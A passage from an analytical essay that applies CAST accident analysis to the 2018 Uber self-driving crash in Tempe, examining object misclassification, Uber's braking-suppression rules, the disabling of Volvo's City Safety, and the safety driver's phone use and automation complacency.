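The record doesn't entirely fit the rules. At 2.6 seconds the software predicted that a newly classified bicycle with no history would stay still, but at 1.2 seconds it assigned a goal to another one. The NTSB says only that path prediction depended on many factors that aren't in its table.

### What a continuous track would have shown

Ryan et al. write that the ADS made wrong predictions because each change of class removed the information about Herzberg's path, so it could not predict where she was going in time to give a warning. The following illustrative calculation uses measurements from the NTSB's final report, but is not the NTSB's own. It estimates how early an unbroken track could have revealed the danger.

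The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. The two through lanes were 13.6 feet each and the bicycle lane was 4 feet, so the remaining 19.8 feet lay beside the median, where the left-turn lanes were forming. The left through lane therefore began 19.8 feet from the median curb, and the right through lane, where the car was traveling, began 33.4 feet from it.

When radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the median curb. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane. Her walking speed was therefore about:

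(19.8 − 10) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) = 5.8 feet per second

This is nearly 4 mph, a brisk walk. At that speed she would cross the left lane in a little under 2.4 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's timeline, she was partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. The calculation did not use that figure, so the match makes the estimate look reasonable.

At 3.9 seconds the car was 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 mph. At that speed, it would reach her line of travel in 3.7 seconds. By then she would have walked another 21 feet and be about 41 feet from the median curb, close to the middle of the car's lane. Software that kept her positions since the first detection and assumed she would continue in a straight line could have predicted the collision 2.7 seconds before the ADS recognised an emergency. The car could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, even within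 Uber ATG's limits on the ADS's braking.

The positions are approximate, but whether Herzberg was 8 or 12 feet from the curb at first detection, she is in the car's lane when the car arrives. Her speed comes out at 6.9 feet per second in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

The calculation also corrects an early estimate of how long she was in the road. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* estimated that she had crossed about 42 feet before the car hit her, which would have taken more than 10 seconds at 3.5 feet per second, the speed engineers assume when they time "walk" signals. The ADS positions are consistent with that distance but suggest she took about 7 seconds. If so, radar detected her less than 2 seconds after she stepped off the median, and late detection was not the problem.

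But a continuous track would have helped only if the software had given her sideways movement enough weight, and the timeline suggests that it might not have. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS continuously classified her as a bicycle. She moved about six feet towards the car's lane in that time, yet the ADS kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. Earlier, it had classified her as "other" for a full second and predicted throughout that she would stay where she was. Ryan et al. therefore overstate the importance of the lost tracking history. The software's assumptions about what each class of object would do were at least as important.

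### A wrong process model with no fault reported

In CAST terms, the ADS was responsible for predicting the paths of people in the road. Its unsafe control action was to continue without braking as a woman crossing on foot entered its lane. Its process model represented her as a stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle moving with the traffic.

The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software applied its rules to a wrong classification. Teaching slides from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, include a similar case, in which a Mars lander built to withstand an impact at 10 km/h hit the ground at 300 km/h. A one-second error in measuring its own motion caused the crash, although every component operated as designed.

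The repeated changes of class were a sign that the process model was unreliable, since an object does not change from a vehicle into a bicycle. Uber's software did not use this sign. When it could not identify an object, it treated the object as stationary, which is risky in a traffic lane.

The ADS tracked Herzberg until impact and never dismissed her as a false detection, so the timeline does not support an explanation that circulated before the NTSB published its evidence. In May 2018 the blog post *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* discussed a leak from inside Uber, according to which engineers had tuned the software too far towards ignoring harmless objects such as plastic bags. More usefully, the post argued that a car should stop unless its software has established that it can ignore what is ahead. Its author accepted that a car which brakes for every piece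 of blowing rubbish is unusable, and in the comments he suggested slowing a little while the software keeps evaluating the object, which would have given Herzberg more time.

An analyst using CAST would also ask why Uber's engineers thought their rules were reasonable. The NTSB does not report their reasons. The engineers may have assumed that an object in a lane would follow it, as most vehicles and bicycles do. A change of class might also mean that the software has confused two objects, so the old positions could belong to the wrong one. Discarding the old positions would be sensible if changes were rare, but it works badly when the class changes several times in about a second, as it did here.

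Classification was also unstable in a Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian in October 2023. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the software dropped its track of her 2 seconds before impact and then classified her only intermittently.

The ADS still classified Herzberg as a bicycle when the car hit her, so the misclassification in Stanton's CAST diagram was not confined to the early seconds. His list of control flaws has no entry for a wrong process model. The closest entry is a control algorithm whose design does not enforce the safety constraints.

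### The claim that the car could not recognise jaywalkers

Many accounts of the crash attribute the failure to a missing instruction about jaywalkers. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's statement that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* described the system as unable to classify Herzberg correctly. The claim still appears in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which reproduces a passage saying that the software misclassified Herzberg because "it had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

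The software could identify pedestrians, and it could predict a path across the middle of a block for someone it steadily classified as one, so Uber had not programmed the car to ignore anyone crossing away from a crosswalk. But the software had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross there. A correct prediction therefore depended on steady classification, and the ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

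The NTSB's wording encouraged the mistake. In its final report, the NTSB wrote that the ADS never classified her as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This seems to conflate two separate problems, classification and goal assignment. Elsewhere in the report, the NTSB describes classification as combining sensor data, and mentions crosswalks only when explaining how the software assigned goals.

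Neither NTSB report explains why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. The bicycle may have caused the error, although she was pushing it on her left, the side away from the car. Ryan et al. note that the ADS used machine learning to detect and classify objects. Such software learns from examples how to tell classes apart, so there may have been no written rule that would explain the error.

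A new rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have helped Herzberg while the software was classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

### Uber's changes and its simulation

After the crash, Uber ATG changed the software so that it could give a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and used all of them, together with the class, to predict the object's path. The NTSB's docket report says that Uber ATG had planned some technical changes before the crash, but not whether they included these two.

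NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made to Herzberg. Uber ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that it would have:

- classified her correctly as a pedestrian at about 88 metres (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact
- predicted that she would cross the road into the car's path
- started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, and so prevented the crash

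Uber ATG ran this simulation on software that its engineers had revised after the crash, and the NTSB does not describe anyone else repeating it. The simulation is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the collision, but weaker evidence of how the new software would handle a different person on a different road.

The simulation also cannot show which change made the difference. The September 2018 version included revisions besides those to path prediction, and it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at a moment when the old software classified her as "other". If that classification had held, even the old rules could have allowed the ADS to predict a path across the road. A fairer test of the new tracking would have kept the old sequence of wrong classifications and changed only how the software used her earlier positions.

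## Why the car did not brake

Better tracking would have let the car slow down in good time. The ADS recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake hard. Stanton merges the limits on Uber's own braking with the loss of Volvo's AEB, as do many accounts that say only that Uber had "disabled emergency braking". Uber ATG gave different reasons for these two decisions, which called for different remedies.

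### Uber's rule for emergencies

The ADS had two limits on its braking. It could decelerate the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the Tempe police found the Volvo could manage on that road. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

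Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The NTSB's final report describes what the ADS did next:

1. It began action suppression. For one second it held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. It gave the safety driver no alert, although Uber ATG was relying on her to take over.
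2. If she had not taken over after one second and the hazard was still there, the ADS worked out whether braking within both limits would prevent the collision.
3. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

At 43 mph, a car that obeys both limits needs about 130 feet to stop, a distance it would cover in two seconds without braking. If the ADS recognised a stationary obstacle in its path less than two seconds before reaching it, the situation was by definition an emergency.

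The third step could rarely apply. If the car could not stop in time within the limits, then a second later, at much the same speed, it would be closer to the hazard and even less able to stop. The ADS would brake hard only if something had changed during that second, such as the hazard moving or the software revising its estimate of the hazard's position. If a person stayed in the car's way, the rule allowed almost no automatic braking.

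The *Preliminary Report* was therefore wrong about the mechanism but nearly right about its effect. It reported Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, but did not mention a one-second delay or a later decision about whether to brake. It also gave the threshold as 6.5 m/s² and said that the system was not designed to alert the driver, when in fact it was designed to do so, but only after the one-second delay.

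IEEE Spectrum's article on the public docket wrongly says that the ADS alerted the driver while it suppressed braking. The final report states that the ADS gave no alert at that point. The ADS did sound an alert as soon as a fault made it disengage, even if the fault affected only data recording, so it would have warned the driver of a recording problem sooner than of an imminent collision.

### The last 1.2 seconds

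When the ADS detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, it was about 73 feet (22.3 metres) from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it would have had to start decelerating immediately at 8.4 m/s², more than Uber ATG allowed.

In the second after action suppression began, the car covered about 61 feet and slowed to 40.5 mph, mainly because of the right turn it had already planned. With 0.2 seconds and about 12 feet left before impact, the ADS checked again and determined that it still could not prevent the collision within its limits. It sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The NTSB could not determine whether the slowdown began before the safety driver took the steering wheel, which disengaged the ADS. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

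In CAST, the delay is a different flaw from those in tracking. The ADS still misclassified Elaine Herzberg, but its process model now correctly included a collision. The control algorithm then delayed the response. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, calls the delay "a feature, not a bug". The delay fits Leveson's account of software that contributes to an accident by working as its developers intended.

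### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have achieved

The NTSB's data allow a rough estimate of how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if it had started braking as soon as the ADS recognised the emergency. This estimate, which is not the NTSB's own, assumes that the car starts at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), the brakes respond without delay, and Herzberg is still in the car's path when it arrives.

If the car brakes at a constant rate *a* from an initial speed *u*, its speed *v* after a distance *d* follows from:

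v² = u² − 2ad

With *a* at 7 m/s² and *d* at 22.3 metres, *v* is 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph. This is too optimistic, because no car reaches 7 m/s² instantly. If jerk is limited to 20 m/s³, deceleration takes 0.35 seconds to build up. The car covers 6.6 metres in that time and loses little speed, then brakes fully over the remaining 15.7 metres. At Uber ATG's actual limit of 5 m/s³, the car reaches her before it is braking fully.

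| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ (the limit at the time) | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ (the limit Uber adopted later) | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (the most the police found possible there) | Stops about 5 feet short |

The middle rows assume that braking builds up from zero. Since the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s², the true speeds could be lower, about 31 mph under the old jerk limit and 22 mph under the new one. A slower car would also have arrived later, by nearly half a second in the 17 mph case. Herzberg could have walked another two or three feet in that time, though perhaps not far enough for her and the bicycle to get clear.

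The jerk limit mattered as much as the better-known delay, action suppression. If Uber ATG had removed only the delay, the ADS would have gone straight to its alert and gentle slowdown, because it could not prevent the collision within its limits. If Uber ATG had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften an impact, the ADS would have started braking 0.2 seconds before impact and slowed the car by less than half a mile per hour. Changing both rules would have reduced the impact speed to 35 mph. Raising the jerk limit as well would have reduced it to 23 mph, at which the car has about a third of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph.

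An early outside estimate came close to this figure. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, the engineer Todd Humphreys said that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in its last 1.3 seconds. A car loses that much speed in 1.3 seconds when it brakes at 6.5 m/s², the threshold in the *Preliminary Report*. But a braking car would have taken longer than 1.3 seconds to reach the pedestrian, and would have kept slowing until then. On Humphreys's apparent assumptions, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph.

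Once the ADS had recognised the emergency, the car could have stopped in time only by braking immediately and as hard as its tyres allowed. The impact happened mostly because the ADS recognised the emergency too late, though Uber ATG's braking rules explain much of the impact's severity.

### The false-alarm argument

Uber ATG told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because the ADS, which was still in development, might detect hazards that did not exist and respond with extreme manoeuvres. *Reality check* (2018), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, describes such false alarms in a Tesla Model 3. While using adaptive cruise control on public roads, the car slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, and seven of those times coincided with tree shadows on the road. The braking was mild, but an IIHS engineer warned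 that harder braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic.

Uber had reason to worry that unnecessary braking would lead to rear-end crashes. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

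The NTSB accepted part of the argument, writing that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because a developmental system will make errors. It objected to the combination of rules. The ADS waited, and then it would not brake to soften an impact, so the car had fewer layers of protection when the software or the driver made a mistake. In the NTSB's view, how dangerous such limits are depends on what other protection there is.

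The false-alarm argument also weakens with time. It justifies a pause to check whether a hazard is real, but a hazard that is still there after a second of checking is less likely to be a false alarm. At that point, however, Uber ATG's rule prohibited hard braking if a collision was unavoidable. The NTSB reports no separate reason for this. The engineers may have distrusted the software's judgement even after the check, or thought that the driver would always have acted by then.

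A shorter check would still have raised the impact speed, but by much less than the rule Uber ATG used. An anonymous commenter on the blog post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* defends a delay of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for an object that appears without warning, but calls a full second far too long. On the assumptions above, a delay of 0.3 seconds followed by braking at the later jerk limit would have meant an impact at about 30 mph.

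Another suggestion in the same discussion is to sound an alarm and brake mildly while the software checks. Someone objects that nearly all such alarms would be false and that nobody can take over within a second. Drivers may indeed learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. But the point about takeover time counts equally against Uber ATG's design, which gave the driver the same second without alerting her that it had started.

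If the ADS really produced too many false alarms to be trusted with the brakes, Uber ATG could also have tested it at lower speeds. At 25 mph a car needs far less room to stop, and unnecessary braking is less dangerous. An analyst using CAST would ask whether anyone at Uber ATG considered this, and whether the people who set the test speed knew how often the software raised false alarms.

### Two controllers for one set of brakes

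City Safety, Volvo's collision-avoidance system, could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. It was designed to warn the driver first, then brake automatically if the driver did not brake or steer away. City Safety switched off when the ADS took over. According to the *Preliminary Report*, Volvo's function for detecting whether the driver is alert also switched off, but the airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed active.

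Stanton had put the deactivation down to false alarms, which do not appear among the reasons the NTSB gives. According to the final report, Uber ATG and Volvo both thought that the two systems could not safely run together, for technical reasons:

- Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other.
- The car's brake module had no way of deciding which command to follow if the ADS and Volvo's AEB both told it to brake.

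CAST treats this as a coordination problem, which arises when two controllers act on the same process. Suppose the ADS plans to steer around an object while braking lightly, but the AEB detects the same object and commands full braking. Each command may make sense on its own, but the car can follow only one, so its designers have to decide in advance which.

Uber ATG and Volvo avoided the conflict by switching off one of the controllers, City Safety. City Safety enforced the constraint that the car should brake for a person ahead if the driver does not. Switching it off was safe only if something else enforced that constraint at least as well, and the ADS did not. The table compares Volvo's later simulation of City Safety with what the ADS recorded.

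| | City Safety, in Volvo's simulation | Uber's ADS, on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a collision course | About 2.5 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Warns the driver | 2.5 seconds before impact | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Begins emergency braking | 1.4 seconds before impact | Never |
| Brakes to soften an unavoidable impact | Yes | No |

The NTSB concluded that Uber ATG had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing its capabilities. Volvo shares some responsibility for this in a CAST analysis, but the entry in Stanton's diagram, that Volvo let Uber disable City Safety, is too vague to explain why. Volvo gave Uber ATG the access it needed to automate the deactivation, and agreed that the systems were incompatible. It would be useful to know whether Volvo's engineers were aware that the ADS, whose emergency braking would replace City Safety, would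 hold back its brakes, but the NTSB does not report this.

The decisions to use action suppression and to disable City Safety also made each other more dangerous. Action suppression delayed the ADS's braking, and City Safety was not running to brake in the meantime. Both decisions relied on the safety driver to prevent a collision, so a single lapse in her attention could remove the safeguard they shared.

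### Would City Safety have prevented the crash?

City Safety recorded nothing useful that night because it was off, so Volvo simulated what it would have done. Engineers combined the car's known position and speed with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, varying her walking speed and crossing angle based on video from the forward-facing cameras. In each version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

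With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 versions. Slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way, so it did not have to stop. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The model detected Herzberg at 50 metres, which the car would cover in 2.5 seconds, so the warning must have sounded almost as soon as she came into range. A real camera at night might have needed longer to detect her. But the simulated AEB did not brake until about a second after the warning, so a short delay in detection could have removed much of the driver's warning time without necessarily delaying the brakes.

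The simulated performance also seems inconsistent with the limits that the NTSB lists for City Safety. The system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by up to 28 mph. At 1.4 seconds before impact, the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, so slowing it to less than 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph. The final report does not explain the difference. If the 28 mph limit had applied, the car would have been travelling at about 15 mph when it hit a pedestrian still in its path.

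Physical tests offer some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy that pushed a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. IIHS notes that the system braked in the dark in the Thatcham test, and reports that an XC90 did extremely well at avoiding pedestrians in the institute's own track tests at 35 mph. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph.

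Thatcham's testing is the most relevant because the other tests used lower speeds. The NTSB's report does not give the number of runs or the car's speed when it hit the dummy.

Tests of other makes give reason for caution about how well automatic braking works in the dark. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by AAA, the American motoring association, reports that none of the cars AAA tested in 2019 avoided a dummy crossing the road at night. When AAA repeated the test at 25 mph with newer versions of the same four models, they avoided the dummy 60% of the time. None of the cars was a Volvo, so these results do not contradict Thatcham's, but they make it harder to assume ideal sensors in a car built in 2017. Test programmes are also changing to reflect conditions on real roads. From 2026, Euro NCAP's assessments put more weight on how robust such systems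 are, according to Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*.

David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, said in 2018 that Volvo's City Safety system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The evidence supports this claim, but it doesn't show that the system would have prevented the crash. City Safety would very probably have slowed the car a great deal. Whether the car would have missed Herzberg depends on how soon the system would have detected her in the dark and how far she would have walked in the extra time that braking gave her.

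### What Uber changed

Uber ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed its braking rules and its arrangement with Volvo.

The ADS no longer suppresses braking in an emergency. Uber ATG removed the delay gradually, first shortening it and testing the effect. When the ADS cannot prevent an impact, only soften it, it now brakes as hard as it is allowed to, and the jerk limit is four times as high, at 20 m/s³. In the calculation above, these changes together reduce the impact speed from 39 to 23 mph.

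Uber ATG told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms or more hard braking in response to them. This only partly weakens the original argument for the delay, because the company had also changed how the software tracked objects, which could itself have reduced false alarms. It was also now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car with the new jerk limit and the old deceleration limit of 7 m/s² can stop in about 36 feet, so many fewer situations count as emergencies. The tests could not show how the ADS would behave without the delay at 45 mph.

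Volvo's collision warning and AEB now stay on while the ADS is driving. Uber ATG moved its radars to a different frequency so that they would not interfere with Volvo's, and the two companies worked out which system has priority when both command emergency braking. The priority depends on circumstances that the NTSB does not list. The companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash, so engineering work could remove the incompatibility they had cited.

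## The safety driver's task and inattention

Because City Safety was off and the ADS was suppressing its braking, only the safety driver could have prevented the collision in the last seconds. Uber ATG had assigned her that task but gave her little information to do it with, and research had long shown that people perform such tasks poorly.

### Duties and feedback

Uber ATG's procedures, as the NTSB describes them, gave her four duties while the ADS was driving:

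- watch the road and the ADS
- keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal
- take control in an emergency to avoid a collision
- note unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard

The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement. With one or two touches she could "tag" something outside the car, odd behaviour by the ADS, or a fault in the equipment. Uber told its operators to tag an event as soon as they safely could. If she took over from the ADS, two icons appeared for 10 seconds so she could record whether the situation had been hazardous. These tasks required her to look away from the road now and then, although her job depended on watching it.

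The third duty was narrower than it sounds, according to a footnote in the final report. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the ADS made an error or misclassified an object. Presumably the company wanted to see how its software coped, so the driver had to judge when an error had become an emergency. At 43 mph, the ADS had to start braking about two seconds before reaching an obstacle to stop within its own braking limits. A person braking as hard as the tyres allowed could wait until about 1.2 seconds before. A driver who waited until the ADS could no longer stop in time would have had less than a second to start braking herself, although an attentive one would probably have noticed earlier that the car was not slowing.

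The safety driver had little feedback to guide her. The ADS gave her no alert about Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before impact, far less than the 3 seconds she had taken to respond to an alert earlier in the trip. That earlier alert had worked as intended. The ADS signalled 19 minutes 25 seconds before the crash that it was disengaging, and she took control. She tagged the event and switched the ADS back on after another 10 seconds.

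In CAST terms, the driver's process model was probably that the ADS was handling the drive and would alert her if it no longer could. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which supported this belief. But the belief was false in emergencies, when action suppression delayed the alert. Her training had covered the system's limitations, and an analyst would want to know whether it had covered this delay.

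### Where she was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, while the car was still in the garage, the inward-facing camera recorded the safety driver taking a phone from a backpack. She put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. NTSB investigators later measured her glances during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads.

| Period | Looking down towards the bottom of the console |
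|---|---|
| All 31.5 minutes | 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes |
| Longest glance | 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue, about 23.5 minutes before the crash |
| Nearly 3 minutes before the crash | 23 glances, seven of them lasting at least 3 seconds and the longest 6.9 seconds |
| Last 6 seconds | About 5 seconds, until she looked up about a second before impact |

At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds. The Tempe police thought the safety driver had looked up only half a second before impact (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*), which is later than the NTSB thought.

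The video shows where she was looking, but not what she was looking at. The evidence for the television show comes from records of the streaming service Hulu, which show her account streaming continually from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. This covers the whole time the car was on public roads. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the 318-page police report refuted her earlier statement to federal investigators that she had not been using her mobile devices.

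The driver told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she was attending to and interacting with the tablet. But the tablet's data show no touches after she switched the ADS back on, 19 minutes before the crash, and nothing on the screen that needed a response. The data could not show whether she was only looking at the tablet, but the video makes that unlikely, because her gaze went to the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone.

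She later gave a different explanation. According to Green's *Death By Uber 1*, part of a human-factors review on the Visual Expert website, she said she was only listening to the show while looking at another phone, which was running Slack, the messaging app that operators used to communicate with managers. Streaming records cannot show whether she was listening or watching. This account conflicts with her earlier one, but she was not watching the road in any of the accounts. The duties that the NTSB lists do not include reading messages while the vehicle is moving.

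### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB estimated how long an attentive driver would have had to respond. It considered two starting points:

- **5.6 seconds before impact**, when the ADS first detected Herzberg. The car was at the end of a bend, about to emerge from under a freeway overpass. Drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her.
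- **3.9 seconds before impact**, when the car left the bend, 243 feet from the crash site. Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, where drivers on a straight road normally look.

The car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking from 44 mph. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have avoided the collision by braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. It summarised this as 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

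These figures are probably too low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time left before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. Its stopping distance *d* from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is:

d = v² ÷ 2a = 19.7² ÷ (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21.5 metres, or about 70 feet

The car was still 70 feet away just under 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver therefore had about 2.7 seconds after leaving the bend, or 4.4 seconds after the first detection, to start braking, minus the brief time the brakes needed to build up force.

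This assumes that the driver could see Herzberg in the dark. Four nights after the crash, the Tempe police tested this under the same lighting. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood at points along her path with a bicycle, while a second officer drove the Volvo towards the site at 5 mph. The second officer could see the first from 637 feet away. That was a best case, because the second officer was driving slowly and knew where to look. But NTSB investigators who were there found that the street lights lit her path well enough, and that nothing would have blocked the driver's view of her from the first detection onwards.

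Herzberg appears in the dashcam footage only about 2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the footage suggests. The night after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that the crash would have been difficult to avoid in any driving mode, autonomous or manual. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that the police later called it "entirely avoidable" and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet before the point of impact.

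In *Death By Uber 3*, Green objects that the police used data on ordinary drivers, who react faster than people supervising automation. He cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle emerged from the left and entered the participant's lane three seconds later. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, and people supervising a highly automated car responded in about 2.4 seconds. Green concludes that many normal drivers would have hit Herzberg even if they had been looking ahead, and that someone supervising automation was even more likely to hit her.

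By the NTSB's figure of 1.9 seconds after the bend, a driver who took 2.4 seconds would have braked too late to stop. By the longer estimate, she would have started braking about 90 feet from the pedestrian and stopped about 20 feet short. That margin is small enough that waiting for the ADS to react could have used it up. But braking a little too late would still have made the impact much less severe, so the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would likely have avoided the crash or mitigated the impact is sound.

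### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system less closely, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The effect is smaller in simple tasks. People are also more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can worsen human monitoring of it.

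Green describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2020) that closely resembles the Tempe crash. Participants supervised a simulated automated car as pedestrians walked beside the road and sometimes crossed in front of it. While the car failed to brake for some of those who crossed, participants stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided them. The car then braked for every pedestrian in a series of trials before failing in one final trial, in which most of the cars hit the pedestrian.

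More recent work suggests that this reliance can develop within days. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people supervise a simulated car on the same city commute five times. A phone holder and a tablet with a video app were within reach. The car handled everything for 22 participants, while the other 23 had to take over five times per drive, with a warning each time.

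Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed without warning, heading for a construction barrier 5.8 seconds away. In the group with the reliable car, 19 of the 22 reacted only after passing a speed limit sign that the car had not responded to. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of those hit the barrier. In the group used to taking over, 15 of 23 reacted after the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds and one hit the barrier. The ADS at Tempe resembled the reliable car more, since it had issued only one takeover request in 39 minutes.

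But 20 of the 22 people with the reliable car avoided the barrier. The simulated car warned them when they looked away for too long, and the safety driver had no such warning. The participants were ordinary drivers, mostly young men, whom the researchers had asked to make the journey as comfortable as possible. Professional operators have training and a job to keep, which should make them more careful, but they also spend far longer watching.

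Few experiments reproduce the safety driver's long hours of monitoring. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) acknowledges that its participants used automated driving for only a few minutes at a time, too briefly to capture the effects of prolonged monitoring. Green thinks no study comes close to the safety driver's situation, and expects the effect to be worse in real driving than in the laboratory.

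*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention, reports that drivers in automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic settings. It cites this against Peter Hancock's argument that people stop noticing things in experiments because the experimenter has imposed an artificial watch on them. Hancock's argument would not excuse Uber ATG in any case, because the company had imposed such a watch on its operators.

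### Whether complacency explains the phone

The NTSB describes the safety driver's 26.5-second glance as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It also concludes that her prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. These findings may conflict, because complacency usually suggests a wandering mind, but she had set up a phone before the drive began.

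Boredom on that trip cannot be why the safety driver started the stream, because it was already running when the car reached public roads. Alertness typically declines after 20 to 30 minutes of a long watch, and sometimes after as few as eight, according to figures that Green cites. Trust built up over the previous months is a more plausible explanation. After some 70 trips on the route, she may have felt that looking away was safe.

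In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that this trust needs explaining, and that it matters little whether the driver was watching Hulu or doing something for work. He calls it "nonsense" to think that anyone could stay focused on the same monotonous road for 73 circuits. He also criticises the term "automation complacency" as folk psychology that places the fault in a person's head instead of her circumstances. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also pointed to the 73 trips in his own statement when he asked why someone would do this, but he stressed that she knew the rule against phones.

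Some of her colleagues were less forgiving. Uber had fired Flavio Beltran, another operator in Tempe, for photographing a plane's contrail while on the road. When Wired asked whether his lapse was so different from hers, he said hers was "above and beyond not doing your job". Uber's records show that it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Using a phone therefore did not make her unusual, but taking a photograph distracts a driver much less than a television show that runs for the whole trip.

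Green also overstates how much the crash violated the safety driver's expectations. He writes that the pedestrian appeared in a very unlikely place, but she and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them to look for them. He adds that such a car should request a takeover in good time. But Uber's procedures required her to watch for hazards herself and not wait for a request.

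Complacency explains why the safety driver felt little risk in looking away, but not why she chose to watch a television show when she knew it was against the rules. It is hard to judge how much of her behaviour came from the job itself without knowing how often other operators looked away on the same route. Uber's cameras could have provided that comparison, but the NTSB's report does not include one. The question matters a great deal to the later criminal case against her but less to Uber ATG's design, because a system that depends on one person's attention has to stay safe whether that person's mind wanders or they deliberately break the rules.

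### From two operators to one

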